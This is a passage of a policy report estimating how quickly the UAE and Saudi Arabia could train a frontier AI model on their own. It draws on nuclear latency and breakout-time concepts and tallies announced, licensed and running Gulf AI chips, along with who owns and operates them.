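# Gulf states that hold AI chips but no frontier lab: how quickly could they train a frontier model alone?

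## What does it mean to hold AI chips without a frontier lab?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are buying large numbers of American artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and both host data centres for American firms. Neither country has a frontier lab, meaning an organisation that has trained models about as capable as the best in the world and can do so again. Their position resembles what nuclear policy calls latency, in which a country owns the machinery for making bomb material but has no bomb. Analysts judge how close such a country is to a weapon by its breakout time. The equivalent question for the Gulf is how long either state would need to train a frontier model alone if the partnerships with American firms ended.

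### Chips, training runs and the frontier

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a fixed recipe for combining them with the user's input. Producing even a short answer takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's GB300, does many thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older chip) that would have the same computing speed.

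Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the long first run, developers feed the network a large body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned a great deal but is still awkward to use. Post-training makes it useful. People show the model how to do tasks or grade its answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, improves its reasoning. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the same chips can do it. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but developers can run many copies of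 a finished model at once, so inference also occupies a great many chips.

The total FLOP of a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the software uses, times the duration. For example, a run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips would take 200 days on 50,000 of the same chips. This holds only if the chips work as one machine. They exchange results constantly during training, so operators usually put them in one place and connect them with fast links. Chips spread across ten cities are a poor substitute for the same number in one place.

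Training a frontier model also takes more than computing power. Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and add the people who make them work together. As an example of what people contribute, they cite the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

A frontier model is one about as capable as the best anywhere at the time, so the bar rises every few months as the leading developers release new models. Rising spending is part of the reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. A state that trained a model as good as last year's best would still be behind the frontier.

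### Nuclear latency and breakout time

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Political scientists long disagreed about which countries had it, because they counted different things. Earlier tallies ranged from 34 to 69 countries, while a stricter one included only five. Several relied on proxies such as steel production, the supply of chemists or the operation of a research reactor. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its top score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb.

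Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, dropped the proxies and listed the plants that can produce fissile material, because they consider producing it the hardest step in building a bomb. They found 241 such plants begun between 1939 and 2012, in 31 countries. Only 10 of those countries went on to build arsenals, and 27 of the 31 had foreign help with at least one plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach count any country with even one operating plant as latent. They concede that some readers will find this a strong assumption, since a laboratory that produces grams of plutonium is far less capable than a bomb factory.

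*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) addresses that objection by grading nuclear latency. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of the book, partial latency means laboratory quantities of fissile material, and full latency means enough for at least one bomb. On that scale, thirteen countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons.

Latency matters to other governments even if no weapon is built. In the book's first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes states that gain leverage by letting rivals know they could arm if provoked. Japan is his usual example. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year, and other analysts' estimates range from less than six months to two years. The evidence that latency protects a country is suggestive at best. Fuhrmann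 and Tkach found that latent states were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a military dispute, but called the result far from definitive. Latency protects a state less if it needs years to arm, because its opponents then have years to apply sanctions, offer inducements or bomb the plants. Iraq had spent much of the 1980s building nuclear infrastructure when it began a crash programme in August 1990, just after invading Kuwait. It hoped for a weapon by April 1991, but the war was over by the end of February and it had no bomb.

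The delay can be measured as breakout time, which usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) gives the common benchmark of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For a country that enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, breakout time depends on how much work the centrifuges can do per month and how enriched the starting uranium already is. Starting with enriched uranium can shorten the time greatly, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

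The nuclear deal that Iran signed in 2015 with the United States and other powers limited both. It cut Iran's centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104, allowed enrichment in only 5,060 of them, and capped the stock at 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* claimed that these limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to twelve or more. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records his remark and reports that the United States left the deal in 2018, that Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and that in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably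 less than one week".

The Iranian case shows several defects in breakout time as a measure. It covers only the production of fissile material, not the other steps needed to build a weapon. When the negotiations ended, American intelligence thought those steps would take Iran a year, and estimated a total of about one year only by assuming that Iran could do them while producing the material. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. Breakout time also measures capacity rather than intent, and Iran's shrank during 2019 and 2020 while the State Department still judged that Iran was doing no weapons work. The estimates assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, though Washington long thought a secret plant more likely. Some of the reduction in breakout time was also permanent. State Department officials said that even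 a full return to the deal's limits would have left it under a year, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

### What carries over to AI chips

Earlier work has compared AI chips to nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues included an appendix called "The Compute-Uranium Analogy" in 2024. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that chips have a strategic weight similar to that of uranium, and proposed that governments track them in the way they restrict fissile material. Both works focus on who has the chips and how to keep them from the wrong people. Latency and breakout time instead describe what the holder could do with the chips and how soon. Compute latency, the counterpart of Fuhrmann's full latency, is having enough AI chips for a frontier training run without having done one. A state with some chips but too few for such a run is closer to partial latency.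 Breakout time, for AI, is the time from deciding to train a frontier model independently to having that model.

Under this second definition, AI breakout time runs until the model is finished, whereas nuclear breakout time runs only until a state has the material for a weapon. If AI breakout time ended at the chips, it would already be zero for any state with enough of them running, and the figure would be useless. The proper comparison is therefore with the estimates of how long Iran would need to build a complete weapon, including the year for everything besides uranium.

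For estimating time, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. It does a known amount of work per second and isn't used up, so the length of a training run is the work required divided by the rate at which the chips do it. Hiring, data collection and chip preparation can overlap, as enrichment and bomb design can, but the main training run comes after them. Breakout time is therefore roughly the length of the longest preparation plus the length of the training run. If enough chips are already prepared, the longest preparation will be something else, such as hiring or data collection.

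The comparison with uranium enrichment is workable because computing power, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it), quantifiable and dependent on a very concentrated supply chain. Large clusters need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips. An outsider can therefore estimate a country's stock with some confidence. In Iran, inspectors counted installed centrifuges separately from those that were enriching uranium. Chips need similar care, because they can be announced, licensed for export, delivered or running, and only running chips can train a model now. The threshold for compute is the FLOP used in recent frontier training runs, though it is less exact than the 25-kilogram threshold for uranium and developers do not always publish it.

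The analogy is weaker on durability. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent. According to Iran's foreign minister, the enriched uranium lies under rubble from the strikes of June 2025. It still worries governments because the material lasts, whereas chips buried under rubble would be scrap. Chips fail even in a well-run data centre, and those that survive become less useful relative to each new generation. The 25-kilogram benchmark for uranium will still apply in ten years, but the compute needed to match the best model keeps rising. If that compute doubled every year, a cluster able to match the best model in three months today would need six months to match next year's and a full year for the one after. A state therefore loses its compute latency unless it keeps buying chips, and any estimate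 of its breakout time soon goes out of date.

Civilian use is a subtler difference, since it is common on the nuclear side too. About 40 per cent of the plants in the Fuhrmann and Tkach data served only civilian purposes, as does Japan's entire programme. But chips in a commercial data centre serve paying customers all day, and a government that wanted them for a training run would have to turn those customers away or break contracts with the firms that own the machines. The switch is mostly a matter of software, though. No gas has to move between buildings, and training uses much of the same equipment as serving customers, so an outside observer could easily miss the change. Iran's declared plants had international inspectors, whereas Sastry and colleagues could list a chip registry and workload monitoring only as proposals. In the Gulf, the most likely witnesses would be the American staff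 who run a site, for as long as they are there.

The largest mismatch with the nuclear case is in what is scarce. Fuhrmann and Tkach could use fissile-material plants as their measure because the material is the hard part of making a bomb. The two Gulf states are buying the part of AI that is easiest to count. If the scarce thing turns out to be a team that has done a frontier run before, a chip total could mislead as the research-reactor index did about Colombia. Sastry and colleagues give a reason to discount this worry. They favour controls on chips precisely because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to contain. If they are right, a state with chips lacks mainly things that spread easily, and experienced people can move there. But in the model in Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a skilled workforce is one of the limits on growth, and a nation can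 create one only with delay and at high cost, or recruit it abroad. Although published methods spread fast, the judgement needed to rescue a failing run on tens of thousands of chips probably spreads more slowly, because few people have it and they have attractive jobs elsewhere. I would rely on the records of new labs, which are much better evidence than the analogy.

A government's intentions are as hard to infer from its chips as from its centrifuges. It may buy chips to sell computing services, attract American companies or diversify away from oil, without planning to train a frontier model. Compute latency describes what it could do with those chips if it later decided to train one.

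### What "independently" means

A state trains a frontier model independently when an organisation that answers to it or to its own companies does both the pre-training and the post-training. Running a model that somebody else trained does not qualify. The distinction matters because anyone can download the trained parameters of capable open-weight models, so a state with chips could have one in service soon after a break with its American partners. That would be enough for many purposes, such as office assistants and programming tools. But the state would depend on a foreign developer for the next release, which could come late, be worse than the models its rivals use, or never come.

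Clancy and Naugle make the same distinction using military aircraft. A country that buys foreign fighter jets has an air force, but it relies on a partner in the supply chain until it can design and build its own jets. They therefore separate national power in AI, which may rest on foreign models, from AI sovereignty, which they measure as the share of a nation's computing power and frontier models that comes from its own sources. Neither Gulf state could be fully sovereign by the aircraft test, since both import their chips. Independent training is a narrower condition, which a state can meet with foreign chips already in the country, published research and engineers hired from abroad, but not with other people's model weights.

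Adapting an open-weight model with further post-training falls in between, and a government in a hurry would find it the most tempting route. In nuclear terms, it resembles starting with uranium that another country has already enriched, because a large part of the work is already done. The resulting model might be very good, and it would make being cut off less damaging. But this does not count as breakout, because the model would still rest on a pre-training run that the state had not shown it could do.

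### Three ways a partnership can end

The time needed also depends on how the Americans leave. In a supply cutoff, no new chips or parts arrive, but everything installed stays in use. Washington could cause one by having the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, stop issuing licences. The state would keep its clusters and the people who run them, but its stock of chips would stop growing and it would gradually fall behind the frontier.

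A service cutoff goes further, also ending access to American staff, cloud software, updates and repairs. The state keeps its chips, but how many remain useful after a year depends on what local engineers can repair and which programs keep working without their makers. The state also loses its nearest source of practical knowledge when it needs it most. Iran's nuclear programme is a partial precedent. The United States assisted it from the 1950s until the revolution of 1979, and Iranian engineers kept whatever knowledge they had gained by then. Similarly, what a Gulf state could do after a service cutoff would depend on how much its own people had been allowed to do beforehand.

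In a hostile break, the state also seizes chips that American firms own or operate. This is the only ending in which its stock of chips could jump overnight, and on paper the jump might turn partial latency into full latency. The owners would be unlikely to help with the transfer, and they may be able to lock the software before they go. The state would also have to plan for active opposition during the months its training run needed. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as ways for one power to stop another's AI project, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. As in the scenario the negotiators of 2015 had in mind, the state would have to finish before foreign powers could stop it.

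## How many AI chips do the UAE and Saudi Arabia have?

Operators have publicly described about 25,000 H100-equivalents running in the UAE and about 3,000 in Saudi Arabia. Both figures are minimums, because operators seldom publish their inventories. Far more chips are planned than are running. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would hold about 2.5 million chips at full size, and in November 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips each.

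Most confusion about Gulf chip numbers comes from mixing up announced, licensed, delivered and running chips. Announced and licensed numbers are usually upper limits, since a buyer with permission to buy "up to" a number of chips doesn't have to buy that many.

### Before the deals of May 2025

G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, got its first very large machines from Cerebras, a Californian firm that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. In July 2023 the two companies announced nine linked supercomputers. They put the first, with 64 Cerebras systems, in California, and a later one in Texas. The machines gave G42 a great deal of computing power, but they were in the United States, and a service cutoff could end G42's access the same day. They therefore don't belong in a count of Gulf chips.

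Saudi Arabia's best-known AI hardware at the time was Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) that serves researchers in many fields. It has 2,800 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU) about as fast as an H100. By early 2025 Groq, an American chip firm, had also installed about 19,000 of its processors in Dammam. Groq designed them for inference, and each has too little memory to be practical for training a large model.

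Buying more chips became harder in 2023. In August, Nvidia told investors that it now needed US licences to sell its best chips to some customers in the Middle East. In October, BIS extended the licence requirement to many countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), the US government in effect prohibited major exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China.

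Microsoft was the main exception. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and was using them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so Microsoft's stock came to roughly 6,800 H100-equivalents.

### The announcements of May 2025

The plans grew with President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. On 15 May, he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 megawatts (MW), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, and the first stage would be a 1 GW data centre.

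Data-centre developers tend to quote electrical power rather than chips, because they settle the power supply years before they choose the hardware. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates roughly 500,000 current chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip including the power used by other equipment. The figure of 2.5 million chips for the whole campus comes from that ratio. A campus of that size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

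The 1 GW part is called Stargate UAE, and G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Nellis reported for Reuters in May 2025 that the first phase would come online in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 2 kilowatts each, those chips would need 200 MW, the size of the first block G42 set out to build.

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced an agreement with Nvidia during the same visit. It planned up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 GB300s, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

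None of these announcements granted an export licence. In October 2025 Maccioni reported for Reuters that the two governments had still not finalised the Abu Dhabi campus deal, because American officials worried about the UAE's close ties to China. G42 was in talks with other American cloud companies about the remaining 4 GW.

### The authorisation of 19 November 2025

The first approval for the two national companies came six months after the visit. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", provided both met security and reporting requirements. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the one that includes the H100.

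The wording doesn't make clear whether 35,000 was the limit for each country or for both together. The Wall Street Journal reads it as 35,000 for each country, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) gives the same number for G42 alone, so the limit was very probably 35,000 each. A smaller ambiguity is whether the limit counts GPUs or modules. Nvidia's GB300 is strictly a module with one CPU and two GPUs, so counting modules would double the computing power. Press reports treat the 35,000 as single GPUs, and so do the conversions below.

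G42 said the chips were for the 200 MW first phase of the campus. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW, roughly a third of that. G42's negotiator, Talal Al Kaissi, told Semafor that the campus would require "a lot more". To fill even the first phase, either the American tenants must bring in chips under their own licences or Washington must raise G42's allowance.

In the same week, Humain spoke of acquiring up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them for sites in the United States. That was about 17 times the number it had permission to buy.

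### What has reached the UAE

On 8 May 2026, nearly six months after the authorisation, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of chips under the new partnership had arrived and more was on the way. Microsoft already had older chips in the country. Neither Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) nor The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* reports a number from him, though The National adds that the shipment included both CPUs and GPUs. It may have been anything from a few racks to most of the 35,000.

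It is unclear whether the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 promised to deliver it in 2026 and expected the full gigawatt in three years. That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 workers were on site at the time. In May 2026, Al Otaiba said the block would come online "very soon".

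El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war. An executive at a state AI company told the newspaper that work on Stargate UAE never stopped, and the newspaper described the first phase as almost finished. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus and would probably split it into several sites (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Spreading the chips out would protect them better but make them harder to use as one machine. G42 told Reuters that work was on plan, with the first 200 MW still due in 2026.

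No launch had been announced by the end of the third quarter. On 27 October Zanon still said that the first 200 MW was expected this year and that progress was unclear. A nearly finished block may well have some racks in use for testing, but it would be wrong to count even 35,000 chips as running, let alone 100,000.

Microsoft's newer chips come under separate licences. The company said that in September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100, so this is roughly 7,500 chips. Microsoft and Khazna, G42's data-centre company, also announced a 200 MW expansion due to start coming online before the end of 2026. The number of newly licensed chips now in use is unknown.

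The clearest evidence of recent Nvidia chips in operation comes from du, a Dubai telephone company. Its 5.1 MW cluster at Dubai Silicon Oasis supports around 4,000 GPUs, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Du and its partner NextGenAI also operate a cluster of more than 13 MW with B300s, the Blackwell GPU in a different type of server. Du has not given a chip count for this second cluster, but Humain plans to use 14 MW for about 6,000 B300s, so 13 MW should be enough for about 5,600. Du is also building a larger facility with Microsoft as its main tenant, and an AI park that could reach 1 GW after five years of construction.

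### What Saudi Arabia has ordered

Humain's most specific plan, from October 2026, covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs in two steps, according to the business publication EnterpriseAM. About 6,000 B300s, using 14 MW, were to start running in Humain's own cloud in the fourth quarter of 2026. From mid-2027, Humain would add about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, using 70 MW. The Rubin part still depends on final agreements, according to The National.

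Humain has set aside 50 MW of the Rubin capacity for an American customer it has not named. At the plan's ratio of power to chips, that is about 15,000 GPUs, more than half of the order. Humain would have about 12,000 left for its own cloud and other customers.

The Rubin chips may also need further approval, because the 2025 authorisation covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s and a faster chip uses up more of it. The 6,000 B300s would leave 29,000 for the 21,000 Rubins, so the plan would exceed the limit if each Rubin counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s. Nvidia advertises a considerably larger performance gain. The American customer could ease the problem by holding its own licence for its share.

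Humain may have already received the 18,000 GB300s announced in May 2025, or the October plan may have replaced them. The fourth quarter of 2026 is not yet over, and no public source confirms that the 6,000 B300s are running.

Other Humain projects are larger on paper and less certain:

- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, agreed with Humain in November 2025 on a Riyadh site with up to 150,000 AI accelerators, a mixture of Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own.
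- AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and the network company Cisco planned a joint venture with Humain of up to 1 GW by 2030, with 100 MW first.
- Qualcomm, better known for phone chips, agreed to supply 200 MW of inference hardware from 2026.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a data centre of 500 MW with Humain.

*Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported at the end of August that the AMD and Cisco work was expanding and that Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was ready to launch that year. A cloud launch does not show how many accelerators the service has, because most cloud customers use ordinary processors.

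Humain is also building with DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, at Oxagon on the Red Sea. The first 100 MW is under construction, and the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of it from the fourth quarter of 2027. Humain says it is aiming for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027. The Nvidia plan for 84 MW is about 5 per cent of that target.

### The counts side by side

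The table converts each project to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 312 trillion FLOP per second, the H100 at about 990 trillion and the GB300 at about 2,500 trillion. An A100 therefore counts as 0.32 of an H100, and a GB300 as 2.5. The B300 is slightly slower than the GB300 but gets the same factor. Rubin is faster than Blackwell by an amount that depends on the number format, so a factor of 2.5 is a minimum for Rubin. Newer chips are also better for training than their H100-equivalents suggest, because peak speed doesn't include memory or networking.

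| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running by early December 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, older chips | 21,500 A100-equivalents | All, before 2025 deals | All, by November 2025 | Yes | 6,800 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, newer chips | 60,400 A100-equivalents, as GB300s | All, September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 19,000 |
| Du, Dubai Silicon Oasis | About 4,000 GPUs | Unknown | By September 2026 | Yes | About 4,000, if H100-class |
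| Du and NextGenAI | Over 13 MW of B300s | Unknown | By September 2026; about 5,600 chips (estimate) | Yes | About 14,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | About 100,000 chips, May 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s to G42, November 2025 | First batch, May 2026; size unknown | Unknown | 250,000 announced; 87,500 licensed |
| Stargate UAE, other 800 MW | Due around late 2028 | Unknown | Unknown | No | About 1 million, if GB300s |
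| KAUST, Shaheen III | 2,800 Grace Hoppers | Unknown | All, by mid-2025 | Yes | 2,800 |
| Humain and Nvidia, first plan | 18,000 GB300s, May 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 45,000 announced; 87,500 licensed |
| Humain and Nvidia, B300s | 6,000 for late 2026 | Probably within Humain's 35,000 | Unknown | Unknown | 15,000 |
| Humain and Nvidia, Rubins | 21,000 from mid-2027 | Unknown | No | No | At least 52,500 |
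| Humain and AWS | Up to 150,000 accelerators, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the mixture |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | 100 MW, then up to 1 GW by 2030 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humain and Qualcomm | 200 MW from 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inference hardware |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

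Some rows overlap, so adding up the last column would double-count some chips. For example, Humain's B300s probably count against the same allowance as its earlier order, and the licensed chips for Stargate UAE are part of the announced 100,000.

The safest total for licensed chips counts each approval once. On that basis, the UAE has about 113,000 H100-equivalents from G42's allowance and Microsoft's two, and Saudi Arabia has 87,500 from Humain's allowance, plus KAUST's chips. These totals exclude any chips that Amazon, Oracle or another American company holds under an unpublicised licence. They also exclude Du's clusters, whose licences are not public.

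The UAE's running total of about 25,000 chips combines Microsoft's and du's, and its largest item is an estimate. The total would be about 44,000 if Microsoft has installed all its newer GB300s, and about 131,000 if G42 has also received and switched on its full allowance. The Saudi total could be anywhere from the 2,800 chips at KAUST to about 90,000 if Humain has already used its whole allowance. Both upper figures are unlikely because the UAE's first shipment came only in May and Humain was still scheduling 6,000 chips for the end of the year.

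### Qatar's allowance and the largest American clusters

On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed in a deal with Qatar to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar operated by American companies. If the chips are as fast as GB300s, QAI's share equals 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the 2025 allowance of either G42 or Humain.

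The department agreed only days ago to authorise exports to Qatar, and no chips have been delivered yet. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* covers the accompanying partnership, but Qatar's state news agency reported no project sites or timetable for it. The UAE's experience suggests that the first shipment could take six months even after approval. Qatar's figure also matters to its neighbours because G42 and Humain can now ask for the same.

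American clusters were already larger than the Gulf's licensed totals in 2025. By mid-2025 xAI had about 230,000 Nvidia chips at its Memphis site, or about 275,000 H100-equivalents by the same conversion. The chips described as running in the UAE today amount to less than a tenth of that, and they are split among different operators and buildings. Humain's entire allowance would be about a third of xAI's total. By October 2025 Anthropic was using nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips across several sites, equal to about 330,000 H100s.

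The first block of Stargate UAE, once filled with 100,000 GB300s, would nearly match xAI's Memphis cluster in mid-2025. But xAI, Meta and OpenAI all planned American sites of about a gigawatt for 2026, and G42 plans for Stargate UAE to reach that size around the end of 2028.

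## Who owns, runs and uses the chips, and under what American rules?

Emirati and Saudi organisations run most of the Gulf chips that operators have publicly reported as operational, but only in small clusters. American companies will run the largest clusters. Based on these public reports, which give minimum counts, the UAE could redirect about 18,000 H100-equivalents today without an American company's cooperation, and Saudi Arabia about 3,000. No published American rule would stop either state from training a frontier model on these chips, but the US government controls the supply of more.

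Control of a data centre is often split among different companies. One company owns the building, with its power and cooling, and another may own the chips. An operator runs the cluster, and its engineers hold the administrator accounts, install the software and decide which jobs start. Customers use the computing time, usually under contract. A government can put guards round the building within an hour, but to start a training run there it needs the operator's accounts or engineers who can rebuild the system without them.

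### Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate its first 200 MW, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. It is less clear who owns the chips. G42 presumably owns the 35,000 GB300s it was allowed to buy for this 200 MW block, which has room for about 100,000.

American partners may own much of the rest. Middle East AI News, citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the project before G42 had its own approval. That sum would buy tens of thousands of chips. The timing suggests that the licences covered American companies.

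The computing time is mainly for OpenAI and its customers. Stargate UAE is part of the OpenAI for Countries programme, and the wider campus is meant to let American cloud companies serve users across a large part of the world. Some of the users will be Emirati, but they will use an American company's models on a system that American engineers run. In a service cutoff, G42 would keep its building and its own chips but lose the operators, and its staff would have to take over a cluster they had not been running.

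### Microsoft, Core42 and du

Microsoft obtained the licences for its chips in the UAE, runs them, and sells the computing time through its own cloud. Khazna, the G42 company that is expanding capacity with Microsoft, supplies the buildings and power. The UAE government could get hold of Microsoft's chips only through a hostile break. Microsoft also owns a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and has a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

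Core42, G42's cloud division, has been building much of its computing capacity in the United States. It is expanding a site at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and signed a lease for 20 MW in Minneapolis in May 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. At 2 kilowatts per chip, those 80 MW would power about 40,000 current chips, more than G42's entire November 2025 allowance. This capacity earns G42 money and gives its engineers practice in running large clusters. But the Emirati government can't enforce its orders on American soil, so the UAE couldn't use these sites after a break with the United States.

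The Emirati state could most easily redirect the chips that belong to du, a telephone company in which state investors hold most of the shares. Du runs the smaller of its two clusters alone and the larger with its partner NextGenAI. It rents the computing time to customers, who would lose it if the state took over the machines. No American company is known to operate either cluster, but Microsoft is to be the main tenant of du's next large facility.

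### Humain's own cloud and its foreign clients

Under Humain's plan of October 2026, 50 MW of the 84 MW is reserved for an American customer, and Humain would keep the other 34 MW, about 40 per cent, for its own cloud.

Including Humain's larger partnerships makes its share much smaller. If the 500 MW data centre planned with xAI went ahead and served only xAI, Humain's 34 MW would be about 6 per cent of the combined capacity. Amazon would presumably run the accelerators at its Riyadh site, as it does elsewhere in its cloud. Humain would gain rent, experience and perhaps a share of the hardware, but its American partners would decide what to run on the chips.

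KAUST's Shaheen III is currently the only large cluster that a Saudi organisation is publicly known to run for training. The university owns and operates it for its researchers, so the government would need only the university's cooperation to use it for a national project.

### What share could a state direct?

The table lists the four parts for each site. Several entries are inferences, because the companies seldom publish their contracts. The last column shows whether a Gulf state could decide what the chips are used for without needing agreement from an American owner, operator or tenant.

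| Site | Building | Chips | Operator | Main users | Could the state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 | G42 for part, American partners probably for the rest | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and its customers | Only after replacing the operators |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Khazna for the expansion | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | No |
| Du's clusters | Probably du | Du or NextGenAI | Du, with NextGenAI at the larger one | Du's customers | Probably |
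| Core42 in the United States | American landlords | Probably Core42 | Core42 | Core42's customers | No |
| KAUST, Shaheen III | KAUST | KAUST | KAUST | Researchers | Yes |
| Humain's B300s | Humain or a partner | Humain | Humain | Humain's cloud customers | Probably, once running |
| Humain's Rubins | Humain or a partner | Unclear | Unclear | American customer for 50 of 70 MW | At most 20 MW |

In the UAE, du's clusters make up about 18,000 of the roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents described as running, or 73 per cent. That share falls to about 41 per cent if Microsoft has switched on all its newer chips. If G42 has also installed its original allowance, the total rises to about 131,000. The state could then direct 14 per cent of the total through du's clusters alone, or 80 per cent if it can also run G42's chips.

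The lower figure is safer for the first months after a break, since OpenAI and Oracle hold the accounts at Stargate UAE. The higher one becomes plausible later if G42 can hire or train people to take over. Even the 18,000 H100-equivalents are split among clusters, the largest of which has about 14,000. Directing them also means breaking contracts with du's customers. A government can force a local company to do that, but it would lose trust.

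Saudi Arabia could direct all of the roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents publicly described as running there. Humain's 6,000 B300s would add 15,000 H100-equivalents. Both countries are adding American-run capacity much faster than their own, so the share of chips each state can direct will probably fall even as the total rises.

### What Washington asks of buyers

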